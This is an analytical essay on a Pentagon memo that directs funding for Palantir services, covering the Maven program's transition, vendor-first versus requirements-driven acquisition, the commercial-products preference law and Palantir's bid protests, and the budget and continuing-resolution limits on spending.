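### Whether the change took effect

Maven seems to have moved to the CDAO. By early August the office had a program director for Maven, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. Her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, placed the job within the department's Research and Engineering branch. On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following President Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) lists Maven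 among the programs the renamed office supports.

Whether Maven became a program of record by the end of September is less certain. Budget documents from the spring already attributed the large increase for 2027 to the "transition" to that status. In August, however, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026), which suggests it had not yet decided. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. Vincent (2026) did the same in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* on 24 November, almost two months after the deadline.

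Feinberg's letter also allowed for delay, telling the Research and Engineering branch to adjust the timeline if any task would hurt the delivery of Maven to its users. The department may have completed the change without announcing it, but more likely it had made only part of the change by the deadline, with the new office in charge and some of the budget or contract work unfinished.

Even the new office is hard to assess from outside. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the program director, less than four months after her appointment became public. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who had the job, even though the letter had promised clear accountability.

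### How the letter compares with the August memo

| | Letter of 9 March | Memo of 4 August |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Maven Smart System | "Palantir services" |
| Budget line | A continuing line of its own | None named |
| Responsible office | CDAO, within Research and Engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; comptroller |
| Contract vehicle | Army enterprise agreement | None named |
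| Purpose | Command decisions in war | Understanding delays in weapons production and maintenance |

The letter also names Palantir's product, so it is not a good example of open competition. But it specifies what to buy, which office is in charge and where the contracts should go, whereas the memo specifies only the supplier and the maximum amount. Feinberg's staff may have explained the rest separately.

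Maven is Palantir's best-known military product, so it is natural to suspect that the memo's money was for it. The system does have uses in supply. In 2024, a Palantir executive told Albon that its applications included "congested logistics". By September 2026, Stanley was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He listed logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, and said that the Iran war had shown the need for a better view of the munitions inventory (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

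These statements show that Maven could do the kind of work Feinberg described, but not that he was paying for it. An inventory records how many missiles the military has, but Feinberg wrote about why new ones were late. The timing also fits poorly. In August, he wrote that Palantir's work was already leading to better processes. Seven weeks later, Stanley told the DefenseTalks conference that the department was "not good at" connecting its data all the way back to the early supply chain and was attacking that challenge "right now".

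The memo's addressees also suggest that it was not about Maven. Feinberg had put Maven under Research and Engineering in March, but he sent the August memo to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose office deals with weapons production. Maven also had no obvious need for a separate search for money, since a request of more than $1.5 billion was already before Congress. It might have needed temporary funding if Congress was late in approving that request, but Feinberg did not mention such a gap in the words quoted from him, and neither did the official who answered DefenseScoop.

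No primary source supports the link between Maven and the memo. The quoted text does not rule it out, but it fits the manufacturing software better.

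## Starting from a requirement and starting from a supplier

Officials normally write down what they need a product to do before they look for a company to supply it, an approach called requirements-driven acquisition. In the quoted passages of his memo, Feinberg named a company and praised its work but didn't specify what its software had to do. The Next Web was referring to this difference when it wrote that the memo "named the supplier first".

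### From a gap to a tested product

In the earlier example of the fictional missile, the motor supplier finds a fault on day 150, but the government office in charge of the missile hears about it only on day 300, too late for a second supplier to help. The office wants software that would have warned it sooner.

| Step | What officials do | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Write down the problem: they learn about late parts too late to replace them | Buying an impressive product that solves nobody's problem |
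| Validated requirement | State that the software must report any threat to the assembly date within two days, and have someone outside the office confirm the need | Paying for something the department already owns or can do without |
| Market research | Find out which companies sell such software, and for how much | Paying to build what is already for sale |
| Solicitation | Invite companies to make offers on the same terms | Giving one company information that the others lack |
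| Evaluation criteria | Publish how they will score the offers before any arrive | Picking a favorite and finding the reasons afterwards |
| Award | Sign a contract and record why the winner won | Making a choice that no auditor can check |
| Testing | Run the software on last year's records and count how many delays it catches | Paying for a good demonstration instead of a good product |

Patt and Greenwalt, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, found that validation for major weapons took more than 800 days under the Pentagon's old joint process. Officials starting a large program also had to do an analysis of alternatives, a formal study of the ways to fill the gap. Comparing offers can then take from weeks to many months.

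A company that objects to a purchase can also file a protest with GAO. Palantir renewed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency on 20 July 2026, and GAO was expected to rule by 28 October, 100 days later, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*. An 800-day validation and one protest of that length would together take about two and a half years, and software can change completely in that time. But most purchases never went through the joint process, so 800 days is not typical of a software order.

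### What changed in 2025

The old joint process was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* describes as the formal process for defining requirements and setting the criteria for judging future programs. The military services sent their requirement documents to a council of their vice chiefs, which had to validate them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Feinberg ordered the end of JCIDS on 20 August 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The order returned the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* notes.

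The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a directive dated 7 November, confirms the change. In it, Feinberg told the council to stop validating the services' documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and instead to rank the joint force's main operational problems each year. Where a law still requires joint validation, the Joint Staff has 15 days to decide. That limit does not apply to the whole 800-day process. A service still has to write and approve its requirement, and the directive sets no time limit for that.

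Hegseth presented the directive and two others in a speech that day, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. The department also released a longer plan, the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which sets out a move "from requirements-based acquisition to solutions-based acquisition". Officials will describe an operational problem and let companies propose and demonstrate solutions, instead of sending them a detailed specification. A product that works in the demonstration becomes eligible for a contract, and officials may prefer a product that arrives sooner to one that meets every requirement. The department also wants to replace much of the analysis of alternatives with experiments and reduce oversight of testing.

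Under this approach, the detailed requirement can be short or come late, but officials must still describe the problem before they choose a supplier. Companies respond to that description, and more than one can bring a product to the demonstration. Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*, argues that the strategy's ideas are not new. Buying commercial products was already policy, and the department had tried some of the other ideas before.

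Officials still have to put several things in writing before a purchase. The services approve requirements as before, and the directive tells them to share the approved ones with the Joint Staff. A contract must state what the government is buying, and a contracting officer who wants to skip competition must justify it in writing. The department has loosened some of its detailed buying rules, with 31 temporary departures from them in force since 1 February 2026, according to a newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School. But the strategy keeps market research and calls for improving it.

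The end of JCIDS does little to explain why Feinberg cited no requirement. JCIDS dealt mainly with weapons and other large military systems, so a contract for data services probably wouldn't have gone through it anyway.

The reforms gave Feinberg a suitable place to raise the problem of late munitions, a new board that he leads with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The board matches money to the highest-ranked operational problems, and both leaders can nominate topics. The quoted passages of the memo mention neither the board nor a ranked problem. Feinberg did not have to use the board, because the directive leaves his legal authority over resources as deputy secretary unchanged.

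The services may also still have been settling their new rules when he wrote the memo. Counting from the date of the November directive, they had until 4 August 2026, coincidentally the date of the memo, to send him their final reform plans.

### The Army's ammunition competition

About six weeks after the memo, the Army announced a Palantir purchase that followed the usual order much more closely. The Army wanted one system to replace nine older ones for managing ammunition, from planning and production to use or disposal. In March, an article in an Army journal had explained that forecasts were inaccurate and that the old systems worked separately, so a unit could change its training schedule without the people who manage its ammunition promptly finding out.

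Terrill reports that the Army judged the competing companies on several key capabilities, including whether they could:

- combine data from the separate older systems
- provide good models for planning and forecasting
- support soldiers with a poor network connection or none.

Palantir won the $48.1 million contract in a competitive selection that had three phases and took six weeks. It has 12 months to develop the software and will then support it for five years.

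This account comes from the Army, and Terrill's report does not name the losing companies or give their number. Combining data from separate systems is also what Palantir's Foundry is best known for, and an official who already prefers one company can write its strengths into the criteria so that only that company can win. There is no evidence that anyone did so here, and soldiers do have to manage ammunition in places with bad connections. But an outsider would need to see the full solicitation and the losing offers to rule it out.

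If officials had opened a competition on 4 August and kept to the Army's six-week timetable, they would have had a winner by 15 September, with 197 of the memo's 239 days left. This comparison is somewhat generous, because the Army had presumably prepared its criteria before the six weeks began. A company starting from nothing might also have delivered little by 31 March. But the Army's example makes it hard to argue that comparing suppliers would have taken too long, especially for a purchase with a ceiling five times as large.

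### Replacing the company's name

A purchase is vendor-first if someone names the supplier before anyone has written down the need or compared rivals. The label describes only the order of events, so a vendor-first purchase can be legal and can turn out well.

One way to test the label is to take Palantir's name out of the memo and put in the function that Feinberg praised. His first instruction would then read roughly as follows:

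> Fund up to $243.9 million, through March 31, 2027, for services that help the department and its prime contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions and delivery vehicles.

In some ways this is better than the original, because an official who received it would know what the money was for and could ask which munitions it covered, how early the warnings had to come and which companies could provide them. It would be a reasonable start on a requirement, though it is not one yet.

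The official would no longer know whom to pay, and the amount would no longer make sense. Nobody could work out $243.9 million from a need to understand delays, because the rewritten sentence leaves out how many weapons, factories or users the services must cover. The figure must be the price of something more specific.

The second instruction, as DefenseScoop quotes it, does not mention Palantir. Its link to the company comes from the memo's subject line, its praise for Palantir and the first instruction. An order to "identify funding options" through 2028 would look like ordinary budget planning in a memo that was headed "Understanding Munitions Delays" and named no company.

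The Army's ammunition purchase easily passes the same test, because the nine old systems, the journal's complaints and the criteria would have been the same if another company had won.

But an instruction to pay the phone bill would also fail the test, because it would name the phone company. Anyone who renews a service names the existing supplier, which isn't suspicious if someone established the need and compared suppliers earlier. The test can show that the memo depends on Palantir's name, but not whether anyone did that work before Feinberg wrote it.

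A department official told DefenseScoop that similar memos go out about many companies, but declined to give examples. If that is true, it is some evidence that the department was not singling out Palantir. It would not make the purchases any less vendor-first, since the department could be naming many suppliers before setting its requirements.

### Two readings of the memo

One reading is that Feinberg was continuing a service whose need was already established. It has four premises:

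1. Before August, some office had written down a need to understand munitions delays.
2. Palantir was already meeting that need under a contract.
3. The money for that contract would run out before 31 March 2027.
4. Feinberg told two officials to cover the shortfall.

Feinberg's wording suggests that Palantir was already doing the work, and there was plenty of existing business to continue. In 2025, the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts, of which 15 were prime contracts and 60 were related. A shortfall is also plausible because the ceiling looks like a calculated amount.

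The weakest premise is that there was a written need. Palantir's shipyard software began as trials that an outside organization paid for, and a successful trial can grow into a large purchase without anyone going back to write the requirement. That people were using the software does not show that anyone had specified what it should do.

The other reading is that Feinberg picked a supplier and left the need for others to find:

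1. Nobody had written down the need for these services or compared suppliers.
2. Feinberg or his advisers decided that Palantir should have the work.
3. The amount came from what Palantir offered to sell.
4. Officials would have to write a requirement afterwards to fit the purchase.

The subject line and the missing product name support this reading, as do two sources who told DefenseScoop that the memo illustrated plans to further speed up Palantir's military offerings. However, Feinberg stated a purpose, and it would be odd for him to praise the results of a service that nobody had asked for. A requirement could also exist without appearing in a one-page memo.

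A mixture of the two is probably more likely than either reading alone. Suppose Palantir's existing service covered three weapons, and Feinberg wanted to extend it to all 14 on the Munitions Acceleration Council's list. A written requirement for the first three would not show that the other 11 needed the same software, or that Palantir was the best company to supply it. The expansion would have started from the supplier even if the original purchase had started from a requirement.

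The department's files could settle most of this:

| Document | If Feinberg continued a service | If he picked the supplier first |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Written before 4 August, for work of the same size | Written later, or missing |
| Existing contract or order | For the same work, with money running short | For different or much smaller work |
| Calculation behind the $243.9 million | Cost of continuing current orders | New quote from Palantir |
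| Market research | Compares Palantir with other companies | Covers only Palantir, or missing |

The date of the requirement would be the most informative single fact, but it would not be conclusive, because officials often rewrite a requirement when they renew a contract. The requirement's scope also matters, since a two-page description of a small trial would not justify a purchase of this size.

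HigherGov lists a March 2026 Army order to Palantir for intelligence-software licenses and field representatives, worth up to $38.7 million over one year. The Army bought them without competition, on the ground that only one company could provide them. That may or may not have been correct, but even this short record describes the purchase well enough for a critic to look for another company that sells the same thing, which nobody can do for unspecified "Palantir services".

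### The case for a working product

Feinberg's defenders can say that he had a working product, which was better than a requirement. People who write requirements years in advance have to guess what technology will be able to do, and often guess wrong. If the software is already running, officials can see whether it finds delays in their own records.

Starting from a requirement can also lead officials to build something they could have bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to commission a custom-built AI system for intelligence analysis, called ASTRA. Palantir protested that a commercial product could already meet the need, and the agency withdrew its solicitation on 24 July 2026, less than two weeks before the memo. GAO never ruled on whether Palantir was right, but the agency had spent more than two months on the dispute and still had no system.

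Bonnie Evangelista argued in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, that delay is especially harmful during a war but rarely hurts the people who cause it. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's summary, Evangelista says a visible failure can end an official's career, while "invisible delay" brings almost no penalty. An official who spends 800 days perfecting a requirement is therefore quite safe, even if soldiers go without the product. By August 2026 the stock of Patriot missiles had fallen by more than 60%, so Feinberg had good reason to worry more about delay than about paperwork.

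Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, welcomed the end of JCIDS for similar reasons, writing that anything that slows delivery "has to go". His company stands to gain from faster buying, though his criticism of the old process may still be right.

These are strong arguments against spending 800 days on a requirement but much weaker arguments for naming a single company, because several companies may have working products. The department's strategy starts from a problem and lets companies compete to solve it. When the department invests in companies to strengthen the industrial base, the strategy calls for an analysis of the alternatives and a final ranking of companies, with reasons for the choice. That process covers investments, not software purchases, but it shows that the department considers such comparisons worth the time.

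Palantir has itself objected when an agency named a supplier too early. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency planned a sole-source award for a related project called Prometheus. Palantir protested that the agency had not adequately researched commercial alternatives, and the agency withdrew the project. A rival could now make the same objection to a sole-source award to Palantir.

Skipping the requirement also makes it harder to tell later whether the product worked. Nobody can show that the warnings came too late without a written standard for how early they should come. The department already has a similar problem with "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the normal buying rules. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, its commitments under them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that the department doesn't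 systematically track how many of the prototypes lead to ordinary production contracts. When JCIDS ended, one service official agreed that the military could now go much faster, but asked Breaking Defense whether it was moving faster in the right direction.

The one good argument left to Feinberg's defenders is that changing suppliers takes time. If Palantir has already connected the records of several missile makers, a new company might need months to do the same, and the department would have fewer warnings in the meantime. That may well justify keeping Palantir until March 2027, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the company without a competition from April 2027 to the end of 2028. Feinberg wrote the memo almost eight months before April 2027, which left time for a selection more than five times as long as the Army's.

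## The legal preference for commercial products

Feinberg's defenders could also cite a law that has, since 1994, required federal agencies to find out whether a commercial product can meet their needs before they pay a company to develop a new one. Palantir has used this rule against the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence on foreign militaries. Feinberg does not mention the rule in the lines DefenseScoop quotes from his memo.

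### What the law requires

The rule comes from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. Congress wanted agencies to buy technology more the way private companies do and to rely less on products built to government specifications, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. For the Defense Department, the rule is now section 3453 of Title 10 of the US Code. Older court rulings cite it as section 2377.

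The current text, which appears in PolicyRisk's *§3453 Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, begins by requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to describe what they need by function, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that sellers of commercial products can compete. For example, an agency could ask to be warned of late parts within two days instead of asking for "Palantir services".

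Agencies must then do market research at three points: before they write new specifications, before they invite offers for any but small contracts, and before they place an order of similar size under an existing contract. They have to use the results to decide whether a commercial product passes any of three tests. The fictional missile office, which wants a warning within two days, might find these products on sale:

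| Test in the law | Product that would pass it |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | Checks delivery dates every day |
| Could meet it after modification | Checks every week, but the seller can change this to every day |
| Could meet it if the agency reasonably changed the requirement | Checks every three days, and the extra day makes no difference to the office |

The third test is the most demanding for officials because they must reconsider their own requirement. If no commercial product passes, they should look for a "nondevelopmental item", roughly a product that already exists but that only governments use, before paying for something new.

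In outline, Section 103 of Title 41 defines a commercial product as one that a company has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or offered to the public, and that is of a type private organizations or the public customarily use for non-governmental purposes. It can remain commercial after minor changes for a government buyer. Because an offer is enough, a product can qualify with few or no private customers. The preference also covers commercial services, such as installing and maintaining a commercial product.

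Another section of the law lets agencies treat products from "nontraditional" defense contractors as commercial, as PolicyRisk explains. Nontraditional contractors are, broadly, companies that have not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules. The "commercial" label is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a product has proved itself in the private market.

The preference has limits. An agency does not have to buy a commercial product that fails to meet its needs, and the law's recurring phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" leaves room for judgment. The law requires agencies, as far as practicable, to give sellers of commercial products "an opportunity to compete", but it does not specify which commercial product an agency must choose.

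### Palantir's case against the Army

The leading case on the rule concerned the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, the Army's main system for processing and sharing intelligence from many kinds of sensors. In 2015 the Army invited offers for a second version. It wanted a single contractor to be the "system data architect, developer, and integrator", according to Justia's summary of *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The winner would design a new data architecture and then connect the Army's intelligence tools to it. The Army planned to pay on a cost-plus basis, covering the developer's costs and adding a fee.

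Palantir already licensed a data platform called Gotham to government customers. It believed Gotham could do the job, perhaps with modifications, but the Army was offering to pay for engineers' work on a system that did not yet exist. A company could not offer a finished product for license on those terms.

Midpage's *Palantir Usg, Inc. v. United States* (2018) lists the Army's market research, which included three requests to companies for information and two studies, one of them by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Some of this work recommended a hybrid that included off-the-shelf software. But in July 2015, an Army report concluded that the department could not buy the development effort as a commercial product. That is nearly true by definition, because development projects aren't sold off the shelf. The legal test is whether a commercial product could meet the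 need behind the project.

Palantir first protested to GAO, which denied the protest in May 2016. The company then sued on 30 June, asking the Court of Federal Claims to set the solicitation aside (Palantir 2016).

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* on 3 November 2016. Both sides accepted that Palantir sold Gotham as a commercial item, so the dispute was about the Army's conduct. The court found that the Army had failed to determine whether commercial items met its needs or could be modified to meet them. It barred the Army from awarding a contract under the solicitation. If the Army still wanted the system, it had to make that determination first.

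The court did not find that Gotham was good enough, and it did not order the Army to buy it. The Army could in principle have done the research properly, found every commercial product unsuitable, and gone back to custom development.

While the government's appeal was pending, Congress enacted a December 2017 law that required the Army's system and its Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and special-operations counterparts to follow the commercial-products rule. The law gave the responsible officials 30 days to certify that future purchases would comply.

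In September 2018, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the injunction. The decision matters mainly because the Army had done market research and still lost. An agency also has to use that research to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs. Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018) said the ruling might become one of the most significant procurement precedents of the decade. The law professor Schooner was more cautious in *Commercial Products and Services*, asking in his subtitle whether the ruling raised the bar for market research or was "much ado about nothing". Agencies can comply by writing a better memo and still buying what they already wanted, but the Army did change its approach.

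After the 2016 ruling, the Army sought commercial products. Palantir competed with Raytheon, a long-established defense contractor, and won the first order in 2019. MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* puts the potential value of the work at more than $800 million over ten years. Raytheon played down its loss, saying the first order covered relatively few systems and the company would compete for later ones.

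The win helped Palantir become a major federal contractor. By 2021 it had $262.7 million in prime contracts and ranked 92nd on an annual list of the largest federal technology contractors, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026). In 2026 it ranked 40th, with more than $1 billion.

### The 2025 executive order and the new statute

President Trump strengthened the preference in 2025. Executive Order 14271, signed on 16 April, directed agencies to buy commercial products and services to the maximum extent practicable, including under the 1994 law. A contracting officer who wanted something non-commercial had to explain why to a senior official, who could refuse. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order directing the Pentagon to give commercial solutions first preference in its purchases.

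Congress then wrote a similar check into the statute. Section 1822 of the defense authorization act of December 2025 bars the Pentagon from buying a non-commercial product until the head of the buying agency determines that no suitable commercial or nondevelopmental one exists. The program manager must confirm this in a memo, and the portfolio acquisition executive, who oversees a group of related programs, must sign it. In *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the change to make it harder for officials to find that no commercial product is available. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes commercial buying as now "the procedural starting point" and predicts slower contracting for companies that sell anything else.

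These checks all apply to officials who want to buy something non-commercial. An official who wants Palantir's software does not have to write a memo under section 1822 explaining why she did not choose another company's commercial product. The 2025 changes therefore made purchases like the one in Feinberg's memo easier to defend against a proposal to build something new, but they did not help justify choosing Palantir over its commercial competitors.

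### The protests of 2026

In 2026 Palantir invoked the rule in a protest against the DIA's Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which the agency began eight years ago to replace a Cold War-era military intelligence system. In the protest, which Axios obtained and reported in *Scoop*, Palantir argued that the DIA was breaking the law and wasting money by building the system from scratch, with unreliable results, while refusing to consider a commercial product.

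A senior national security official in the White House told Axios that any company should be able to compete, and that "swift action" to ensure this would not be a surprise. The official said that Hegseth, the DIA or the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, could cancel MARS and rethink it. The official also cited "several EOs" on buying private technology but did not name them.

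The DIA replied that MARS already used "predominantly commercial off the shelf software". This defense has some merit, because the law also tells agencies to use commercial products as components of larger systems. But the agency would still have needed to ask whether one commercial product could replace most of the system. Assembling commercial parts can be a large custom project. HigherGov's *MARS ADOS* (2026), a forecast of the planned purchase, describes $1 billion to $2 billion of engineering and other services to maintain and modernize MARS.

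Palantir filed a separate protest over ASTRA on 20 July, four days before the DIA withdrew that solicitation. Inside Unmanned Systems treats a protest from May, B-424519.1, as the first round of the ASTRA dispute, but that protest was probably about MARS. GAO lists the file number under a solicitation from GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which the forecast names as the buyer for MARS. The ASTRA dispute therefore probably lasted four days, not two months.

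| Project | Buyer | Palantir's challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army intelligence system | Army | 2016 | Court stopped the award |
| Prometheus | DIA | 2025 | Dismissed after the DIA changed course |
| MARS | GSA, for the DIA | Probably May 2026 | Probably dismissed on 3 June |
| ASTRA | DIA | July 2026 | Solicitation withdrawn on 24 July |

OrangeSlices' *Protest Dismissed* dates the dismissal in the GSA case to 3 June. The site, which tracks federal contracts, doesn't name the program either and warns that a dismissal often means the agency has agreed to fix something.

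GAO posted another dismissal on 27 August, this time of a Palantir protest against the DIA. The listing, GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (Unknown)* (2026), gives the solicitation number as "Unknown" and names no program. The dismissal probably closed the ASTRA case, since the DIA was the buyer and had already withdrawn the solicitation, though it may concern a later filing over MARS.

GAO has not published its reason for either dismissal. If the August case was ASTRA, GAO probably dismissed it because the withdrawal left nothing to decide. Neither listing shows whether Palantir's argument was right. The company's only legal victories on this rule came in 2016 and 2018, although agencies have since changed their plans after Palantir complained.

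### Does the preference support the memo?

The argument for Feinberg would go roughly as follows:

1. The law tells the department to prefer a commercial product that meets its needs to a custom-built one.
2. Palantir's software is a commercial product.
3. It meets the department's need to understand delays in munitions.
4. Therefore, the department should buy Palantir's software.

The first premise is correct, and since December 2025 it has been an understatement. The second is very likely true of Foundry, the platform behind Palantir's factory software, because the company sells it widely to private businesses. It is less certain to be true of everything "Palantir services" might include. If some of the money paid Palantir's engineers to write new software for the department alone, officials would have to check whether that software qualified as commercial.

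Feinberg's praise for the company only weakly supports the third premise. An official applying the law's three tests must compare the product with a requirement, and the quoted text of the memo does not contain one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If two other companies also sold software that finds late parts, every premise would be true of their products too, and the same reasoning would lead the department to buy from all three. The preference can rule out a custom-built system, but the department needs another reason to choose between commercial ones. Nothing in the quoted text suggests that anyone had proposed a custom-built alternative to Palantir.

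A defender could reply that if Palantir's product is already proven, there may be little to compare it with. The Army seems to have taken a similar view of its $10 billion enterprise agreement with Palantir. According to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*, the Army awarded the agreement without competition because it believed only one company could provide what it was buying.

However, that purchase is officially described as an agreement for Palantir's "commercial solutions". An agency that defines its need as Palantir's products is likely to find that only Palantir can supply them. A finding that only Palantir could detect late missile parts would be much more informative, but officials would have to look at other companies' software to make it.

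The Army's intelligence system is the best evidence against the reply. Palantir had an existing product, a court victory and support from Congress, yet the Army still compared it with Raytheon. The comparison was useful even though Palantir won, because the Army could not have known the result beforehand and the competition gave it a second offer to judge Palantir's against.

Officials can still look for competitors before they spend the memo's money. The enterprise agreement allows orders of up to $1 billion, so they could use it to spend the full $243.9 million in one order, but the law requires market research before an order of that size. They could technically satisfy this requirement by showing that Palantir's product is commercial and meets the need, without seriously considering rivals. Separate rules for sole-source contracts determine whether they may then skip a competition.

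The lack of a rival offer matters more for a commercial product than for a custom-built one. Ralph White, a procurement lawyer at GAO, told MuckRock that the government generally does not ask the seller of a commercial item about its manufacturing costs or profits. That makes sense for an electric fan, White's example, because a buyer can easily check what other shops charge. Comparing prices is harder for Palantir's military work because much of its pricing information is reportedly classified. The law requires officials to use market research to judge whether a commercial price is reasonable, and it lets them ask the seller for relevant information. For this purchase, they could start by asking what private manufacturers pay Palantir for similar software.

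## How an instruction to fund becomes a contract

Feinberg's memo did not give officials any money they could legally spend on software, which they need before they can argue about Palantir's price. Much of the coverage blurred this point. Defense One wrote in its headline that the Pentagon "hands" Palantir the work, which would require a contract. Jamison writes that officials are to "allocate" money, which is a budget decision. The Next Web was more careful, noting that a directive to find funding is different from an award.

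| Act | Who can do it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to fund | A senior official, such as Feinberg | Subordinates must look for money |
| Moving money | The comptroller, within limits set by Congress | An office has more to spend |
| Obligation | A contracting officer | The government must pay if the company delivers |
| Payment | The department's finance service, once an official has accepted the work | The company receives money |

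As deputy secretary, Feinberg can tell the comptroller to treat Palantir's services as a priority. He can't provide money that Congress hasn't, and a memo to two subordinates does not bind the government to buy from Palantir. A contracting officer must check that a purchase meets every legal requirement before signing and refuse if it doesn't, though refusing is probably hard when the deputy secretary has already named the company.

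### Purpose, time and amount

An appropriation is a law that permits an agency to spend public money. Congress limits each one by purpose, time and amount.

The Pentagon pays for services and subscriptions from its operation and maintenance accounts, equipment from its procurement accounts, and development from its research accounts. Renting finished software would normally be an operation and maintenance cost, while paying Palantir's engineers to write new software might count as development. To use a missile procurement account, an official would have to show that the software was a necessary part of buying the missiles. Without a named product, an outsider can't tell which account applies.

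Officials normally have one year to commit operation and maintenance money, two years for research money and three for most procurement money. They then have another five years to pay bills on those commitments.

Money budgeted for one fiscal year normally pays for that year's needs. The period in Feinberg's first instruction crosses 1 October 2026, the start of fiscal 2027, so it would ordinarily draw on both years' budgets, with about a quarter of the work falling in fiscal 2026 if Palantir worked at an even pace. However, the law lets the Defense Department charge a service contract of up to 12 months entirely to the fiscal year in which it starts, even if it ends in the next. Officials who signed orders by 30 September could therefore have paid for Palantir's work through March entirely with 2026 money.

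The second period in Feinberg's memo overlaps three fiscal years, 2027 to 2029. Congress had not passed a defense budget for any of them when he wrote it, so he could ask for little more than "funding options". Much of the money will also depend on the House, which Democrats are due to control from January 2027.

The Antideficiency Act limits the amount by forbidding officials to commit more than Congress has provided. Anyone who knowingly does so can go to prison. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reports a 2026 base budget of $838.5 billion. The memo's ceiling is about 0.03% of that, which is small by the Pentagon's standards. The difficulty is finding the money in a suitable account before it expires.

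If the offices that use Palantir's software already have enough money, none needs to be moved. Otherwise the comptroller can reprogram money, which means moving it from one use to another within the same account. The department can make small changes on its own, but it asks the defense committees in Congress before making larger ones or starting something new. In recent years the threshold for asking has been far below $243.9 million.

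The Defense Department can transfer money between accounts only if a law permits it. Congress normally grants this permission in each year's defense appropriations act, with a cap on the total. The money must go to unforeseen military needs that are more important than the original ones, and the department can't use it for anything that Congress has refused to fund. By custom, the department also seeks approval from congressional committees first, but in 2019 it moved $1 billion toward a border wall after House committees objected.

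A wartime shortage of missiles would probably count as an unforeseen need. It's less clear that renewing a software subscription would, because a department that already uses a product can foresee the renewal.

### The stopgap budget

Fiscal 2027 began without a full-year budget. On 2 September 2026, Trump signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds most spending at the previous year's level, through 11 December. According to GAO figures cited by Hadley, this is the 38th time in 50 years that the department has started the year on temporary funding. The shortfall is unusually large this time because the stopgap continues a base budget 44% smaller than the $1.5 trillion the department requested.

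GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* lists the main restrictions on the Pentagon, which may not produce items that had no production money in fiscal 2026 or earlier, raise production rates, or begin any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) defines a project narrowly, down to individual budget lines and some of their subdivisions. It also requires agencies to take only "the most limited funding action" that will keep existing work going.

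These restrictions matter much more if Feinberg was starting a new project than if he was continuing an existing one. If Palantir was already doing this work under a budget line that had money in 2026, officials could keep paying for it, but a new project would have to wait for a full-year budget. An expansion is harder to classify. The law restricts projects rather than suppliers, so an office that already bought data services could perhaps buy more from Palantir by spending less on something else in the same line.

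One exception that might help allows the department to spend up to $2.853 billion from its defense-wide procurement account on "National Security Systems". In federal law, that term usually covers classified systems and those used for intelligence, command or weapons, but not routine logistics software, so Maven would fit it better than a program that tracks late missile parts.

The committee's text is dated 2 August, two days before the memo, so Feinberg may well have known that a stopgap was coming. An official who expected one would have good reason to get orders signed before 1 October. The table splits the memo's ceiling by the budget in force, assuming that Palantir works at an even pace:

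| Period | Days | Value of the work | Budget in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August to 30 September 2026 | 58 | $58.9 million | Full-year 2026 budget |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | 72 | $73.2 million | Stopgap |
| 12 December 2026 to 31 March 2027 | 110 | $111.8 million | Undecided in early December |

Another stopgap is the most likely outcome for the last period. The Senate's full-year defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested extending current funding through 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. The memo's first period also ends on 31 March, but that is the midpoint of the fiscal year, so the match may not mean much.

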